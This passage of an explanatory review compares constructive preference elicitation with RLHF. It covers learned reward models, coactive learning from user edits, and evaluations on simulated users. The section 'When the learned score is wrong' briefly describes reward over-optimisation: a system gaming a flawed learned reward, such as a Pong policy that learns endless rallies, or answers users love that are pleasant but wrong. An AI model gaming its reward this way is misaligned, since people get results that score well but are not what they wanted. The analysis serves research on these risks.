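Dragone and colleagues tested PCL on one artificial problem and two realistic ones, again with simulated users. The artificial problem was a 4 × 4 grid, which is small enough for a solver to handle in one piece, so they could compare PCL with coactive learning on the whole object.

In one realistic task, planning a week of training with 35 slots, regret was low after about 50 rounds. In the other, furnishing a hotel with 15 rooms, regret fell to about a tenth of its starting value in about 100 rounds. If the program works through the days or rooms in turn, the user makes about seven improvements to each. That seems manageable for one day of training, but a hotel owner would still have to make about 100 changes in total.

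The case for PCL rests partly on the idea that small parts are easier to judge. Dragone and colleagues cite other studies of decision-making to support this but did not measure it themselves. It is very likely true of a single question. It is harder to say whether the whole conversation is less tiring, since PCL may replace a few difficult changes with many easy ones. In the 2018 overview, they also noted that a partial configuration may give the program less information than a complete one, and left open how to make up for that.

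### Later approaches to large objects

Later researchers have handled large objects in other ways, and the methods closest to PCL don't build on it. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes questions that mention only a few attributes, such as "truck or coupe?", and ask the user to assume that everything else is equal. The user then doesn't have to compare two cars with dozens of attributes each. Such questions also help when she doesn't know enough about an item to judge it, such as a film she hasn't seen.

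PCL shows the user what surrounds a part, while a question about a few attributes leaves out the context, which is a problem when the answer depends on it. For example, the weekend traveller can't say whether she would rather spend Saturday in Rome or Florence until she knows where she will be on Sunday.

Defresne and colleagues reduced the solver's work without splitting the object. Their pool of ready-made solutions made questions almost instant, and building it for routes with 100 stops took less than 20 minutes, all before the conversation began. But the user still has to compare complete routes, so the method does little for someone who finds them too long to judge.

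The nearest thing to PCL with real people is *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025), in which a program learned which explanations people find easy to follow. Each step of an explanation uses some known facts and rules to fill in one more piece of the puzzle. The shortest step isn't always the clearest. In one Sudoku example, a step with eight facts and one rule is easier to understand than a step with four facts and three rules.

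The program showed users two possible steps at a time and learned a single set of weights for all steps. Foschini and colleagues started from the Choice Perceptron but found that its second option was often no better than the first on any feature, so the answer was obvious. Their version, MACHOP, requires the second option to be better on at least one feature. It also looks for differences in features that seem important or that it has rarely tested. With simulated users, these changes and a better way of scaling the features reduced regret by about 80%.

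They then tested both methods on 30 people, who compared the learned explanations with the shortest ones on a new Sudoku. After 10 questions, the participants mostly preferred the shortest explanations. After 30, they chose MACHOP's explanations 71% of the time and, in a separate comparison, the Choice Perceptron's 45% of the time. After 50, the figures were 73% and 39%. Each participant judged about 400 pairs, including those used for the evaluation, in 45 to 90 minutes.

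This is good evidence that people can judge small pieces quickly and consistently enough for a program to learn from them, which PCL also needs. It is weaker evidence for decomposition itself, because Foschini and colleagues define the best explanation as the one that takes the best available step each time. No feature depends on how two steps fit together, so if a reader prefers an explanation that finishes one corner of the grid before moving to the next, their program can't represent that preference.

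## What carries over to training AI on human preferences

Companies tune chatbots through a process much like the elicitation loop. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns from their choices to score answers, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and reinforcement learning means training by trial and error on a numerical reward. Despite the similarity, the dates and citations don't support treating constructive preference elicitation as an early version of RLHF.

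### Dates and citations

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) gave the idea a formal framework. CLEO appeared three years later.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in June 2017, extended the approach to large neural networks, and later researchers often cite it as the starting point of RLHF. It cites nothing by Teso, Passerini or Dragone, and nothing on coactive learning. Dragone and colleagues submitted their overview four months later and don't cite Christiano's paper or the two lines of work that paper builds on. The only publication in both reference lists is Bradley and Terry's 1952 article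 on paired comparisons.

So there is no sign of influence in either direction. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the basic approach of Riad Akrour and co-authors, and collect feedback in a way that closely follows a method Aaron Wilson and co-authors published in 2012. Akrour's reward was already a weighted sum of hand-written features, so even the linear form was used in reinforcement learning before CLEO. The resemblance probably comes from a shared background in older research on preferences. For example, Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the 2012 framework and a survey of preferences in AI that Dragone and colleagues cite.

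### The two loops side by side

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Their system has a *policy*, the network that chooses actions, and a separate reward model. Four things happen in parallel:

1. The policy acts and produces recordings of its behaviour.
2. The system shows a person two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the answers so far.
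4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn more of the predicted reward.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward r, and the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(Σ r in clip 1) / (exp(Σ r in clip 1) + exp(Σ r in clip 2))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the total reward of a clip as its utility. If r were a weighted sum of features, the total would be the same weights applied to the clip's summed features. The linear utility of the constructive methods is therefore a special case of a reward model. Fitting it to one answer by a small step in the best direction gives

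w ← w + η (1 − P) (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

where P is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. This is the add-and-subtract rule, scaled by how surprising the answer was. When the tourist picks trip B over trip A and the weights start at zero, P is 50%, so with η = 1 the program takes half a step. The new weights already predict her choice with a probability of 99.6%, so the same answer a second time would change almost nothing.

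The constructive researchers mostly used the formula to simulate users, while Christiano and colleagues used it to learn from real ones. Christiano's group also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy questions. Under that assumption, a person chooses the worse option at least 5% of the time, however far apart the options are. The simulated users in the SetMargin tests almost never chose the worse of two clearly different options.

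To choose questions, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the clips for which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, relying on these differences alone worked worse than picking clips at random. SetMargin's competing guesses serve a similar purpose, but SetMargin also requires each option to score well.

With 700 human answers, the system nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. One of the robots also learned to do backflips from 900 answers in less than an hour. On most of the robot tasks, a real person's answer was 50% to 100% as useful as a perfect simulated one. The constructive methods mostly lack this kind of evidence, though a two-second clip is much easier to judge than a ten-step trip.

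Christiano and colleagues also estimated that 5,000 answers take five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They saw little to gain from asking fewer questions. That makes sense when paid contractors answer the questions, but a tourist planning her own holiday wouldn't answer nearly that many.

### When the learned score is wrong

*Reward over-optimisation* happens when a system scores well on the learned reward but doesn't give people what they want. Constructive systems run this risk too, because they also maximise an estimate of what the user wants. The two approaches differ in how the problem arises and who is likely to notice it.

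With hand-written features, the usual cause is a missing feature. If nobody wrote one for time spent on trains, the solver can fill a holiday with train journeys without lowering the score. But a designer can read the list of features and notice what is missing, or the user can point it out, as in Coactive Critiquing. A neural network can learn tastes that nobody wrote down, but it can also reward something that only tends to accompany good behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues note that comparisons make this mistake more likely, because each one conveys little information. The mistake is also harder to find, since the network has no readable list of features.

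Pooling many people's comparisons adds another problem. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A reward model fitted to their comparisons gives short answers a slightly higher score, by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. A system that maximises this score gives everyone short answers, including the 40% who prefer long ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, describes a reward model that predicts whether users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Training a language model on this reward alongside helpfulness and safety goals raised the number of these reactions by 28% in live tests. That is good evidence that the reward model predicts reactions, but the average can rise while some users get worse answers, and people may love an answer that is pleasant but wrong. A constructive system learns from the person who will use the result, so she can at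 least reject a result she doesn't want.

The timing of people's answers also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The four-trip example has the same problem on a small scale. If learning had stopped after the first answer, the program would have sent the traveller to the beach for all three days.

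Developers of language models often train on large batches of comparisons collected beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) presents a method that aims to need fewer comparisons by choosing which ones to ask for. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which a system learned much more when people picked the best of its top five options than when they picked from a random set. This supports the Choice Perceptron's practice of always showing the option it currently ranks highest.

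Exact solving can make over-optimisation worse. The solver finds the configuration with the highest estimated score, even if that score is high only because a weight is wrong. A trained policy searches less thoroughly, and language-model developers usually hold it back further by maximising

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀)

where KL measures how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π₀, and β sets the price of moving. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty, whereas no estimated score can make a solver exceed the tourist's budget. The solver's protection is absolute but narrow, because it covers only rules that someone can write as formulas. That is easy for a budget and very hard for honesty.

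### From coactive learning to edited drafts

Coactive learning provides a more direct link to language models. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) treats a user's edit of a draft as an improvement. Thorsten Joachims, who introduced coactive learning with Shivaswamy, co-wrote the paper. It cites that earlier work and Christiano's paper, but none of the constructive papers, which built on coactive learning separately.

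Their method, CoRLL, records that the user prefers the edited text to the draft. It then updates the language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. They prove that the average regret after T rounds is at most

(L + Σ ξ) / (αT)

where L is the total utility at stake in the pairs that the model ranked wrongly. The draft was the model's top choice, so the model must have ranked it above the edit, and everything the user gained by editing counts towards L. For a linear utility, L is at most 2R‖w\*‖√T, which gives the original coactive bound. No such limit is known for a neural network, so the theorem says what to minimise but can't promise that training will succeed.

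No solver can find the best possible text, so CoRLL samples several drafts and keeps the one it scores highest. In a small test, sampling three drafts gave clearly better results than sampling one, but sampling nine hardly improved them further.

The users were simulated here too. A stronger expert model either rewrote the last few words of a draft or supplied a slightly better answer. For comparison, the researchers trained another model in the usual way, on choices between two of its own answers. GPT-4 then judged each trained model against the original. When the expert supplied slightly better answers, the model trained with CoRLL won 67% of the time on summaries and 59% on helpful conversation, while the model trained on choices won 56% and 54%. The results were about the same with noisy feedback, even though the share of "improvements" that made the text worse eventually rose above 35%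 on summaries and 45% on conversation.

Edits did better partly because they came from a better writer than the model, while the ordinary comparisons contained only the model's own text. Real users who know their subject would have the same advantage. Someone who only fixes typos would teach the model much less.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) study almost the same situation as coactive learning, though they don't cite that work. They point out that a program can copy the edited text, learn that the edited text is better than the draft, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty. Copying works well when users often turn a draft into the ideal text. Learning from the preference is safer when they fix only part of the draft, which is the case coactive learning was designed for.

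They tested the first two approaches and two combinations. One combination trains on both signals at once. The other trains several models separately and learns during use which model's drafts need the least editing. A language model played the user, with hidden preferences such as "bullet points, brief". The training data came from strong users, who corrected everything they disliked, or weak users, who corrected only some of it. The final test always used strong users. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

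| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training a model to copy users' edits barely improved its summaries when the edits came from weak users. With strong users, training only on preferences made summaries worse than no training at all. Misra and colleagues noticed that models trained only on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and trimmed the repetition before measuring. A model can learn that one text is better than another without learning how to write a good one, so it helps to train it to copy the edits as well.

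The amount of editing is an imperfect measure of how much a change matters. Correcting the date of a meeting takes one word, while changing the tone of an email may take fifty, but the wrong date could matter far more.

Some evidence from real people suggests that signals requiring even less effort than editing can help predict preferences. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read chatbot answers. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, a useful gain, though the model was still wrong about more than a third of preferences.

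*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that predicts the user's reply to a draft and revises the draft before showing it. Training it to make these predictions improved its revisions. In coding tasks, the overlap between predicted and actual replies was 44 on a 100-point scale with this training and 13 without it. In mathematics, the overlap was only 20 with the training and 14 without it.

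### Reasons and steps

In Coactive Critiquing, users explain why they prefer one configuration to another, and some language-model systems now use written comments in a similar way. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) presents a system that uses a person's comparisons and comments to find the language model she likes best. In the paper's analysis, an informative comment lowers the bound on regret, and a misleading one raises it by a limited amount. CUPID accepts ordinary sentences, whereas Teso and colleagues assumed that an interface would turn users' sentences into formulas. But comments in CUPID shift the system's estimates rather than adding a named feature that a designer can inspect, as critiques do in Coactive Critiquing.

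Real comments are also less dependable than simulated critiques. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on users' replies to chatbot answers, as well as on whether the users were satisfied. Using the content of the replies improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

Feedback on single steps is the closest counterpart to PCL's work on parts. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a crowd gives feedback after a program finishes a task, but only on the steps where the program's uncertainty was highest. Language-model developers have also asked people to mark individual steps in solutions to math problems. In both cases, people judge a step the program has taken, while a PCL user changes the part herself.

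Christiano and colleagues offer some support for PCL's assumption that small pieces are easier to judge. Akrour's group had asked people to compare complete recordings. Christiano's team used short clips instead, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. They also found that very short clips were inefficient, because people needed a while to work out what was happening. A designer who splits a holiday into parts faces the same trade-off.

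### Learning from several users

*Constructive Preference Elicitation for Multiple Users with Setwise Max-margin* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2017) explores a middle way between learning from one person and pooling everyone's answers. It extends SetMargin to a group whose members each want their own configuration. The program keeps several estimates of each user's weights, compares them to find people with similar tastes, and uses what it learns about one person to help estimate another's preferences. It also chooses whom to ask next. In simulations, this worked better than simple adaptations of single-user methods.

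Some current reward models serve the same purpose with a single network. *The Era Of Real-world Human Interaction* describes one that takes user information as input, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. In the example of short and long answers, either approach could satisfy both groups if it identified users correctly. A user placed in the wrong group would get answers suited to other people until her own feedback corrected the mistake.

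### What the researchers did next

Passerini, Teso and Viappiani later applied preference elicitation to *algorithmic recourse*, which is advice on how to reverse an automated decision such as a refused loan. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2024), written with Giovanni De Toni and Bruno Lepri, the applicant chooses between possible plans, and the program learns from her choices how hard each action is for her. One person may find it easier to change jobs than to move house, while another finds moving easier, so two people refused the same loan may need different advice.

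Teso continued to work on reasons in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), where he and Kristian Kersting have the program explain its prediction and let the user correct the explanation. The explanation can reveal that the program got the right answer for the wrong reason, such as recognising a type of photograph by its watermark.

In *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025), Passerini and four co-authors argue that research should pay more attention to how people and language models make decisions together, including the biases on both sides that can undermine this. The goals they propose are for people and models to understand each other better and to perform better together than either would alone.
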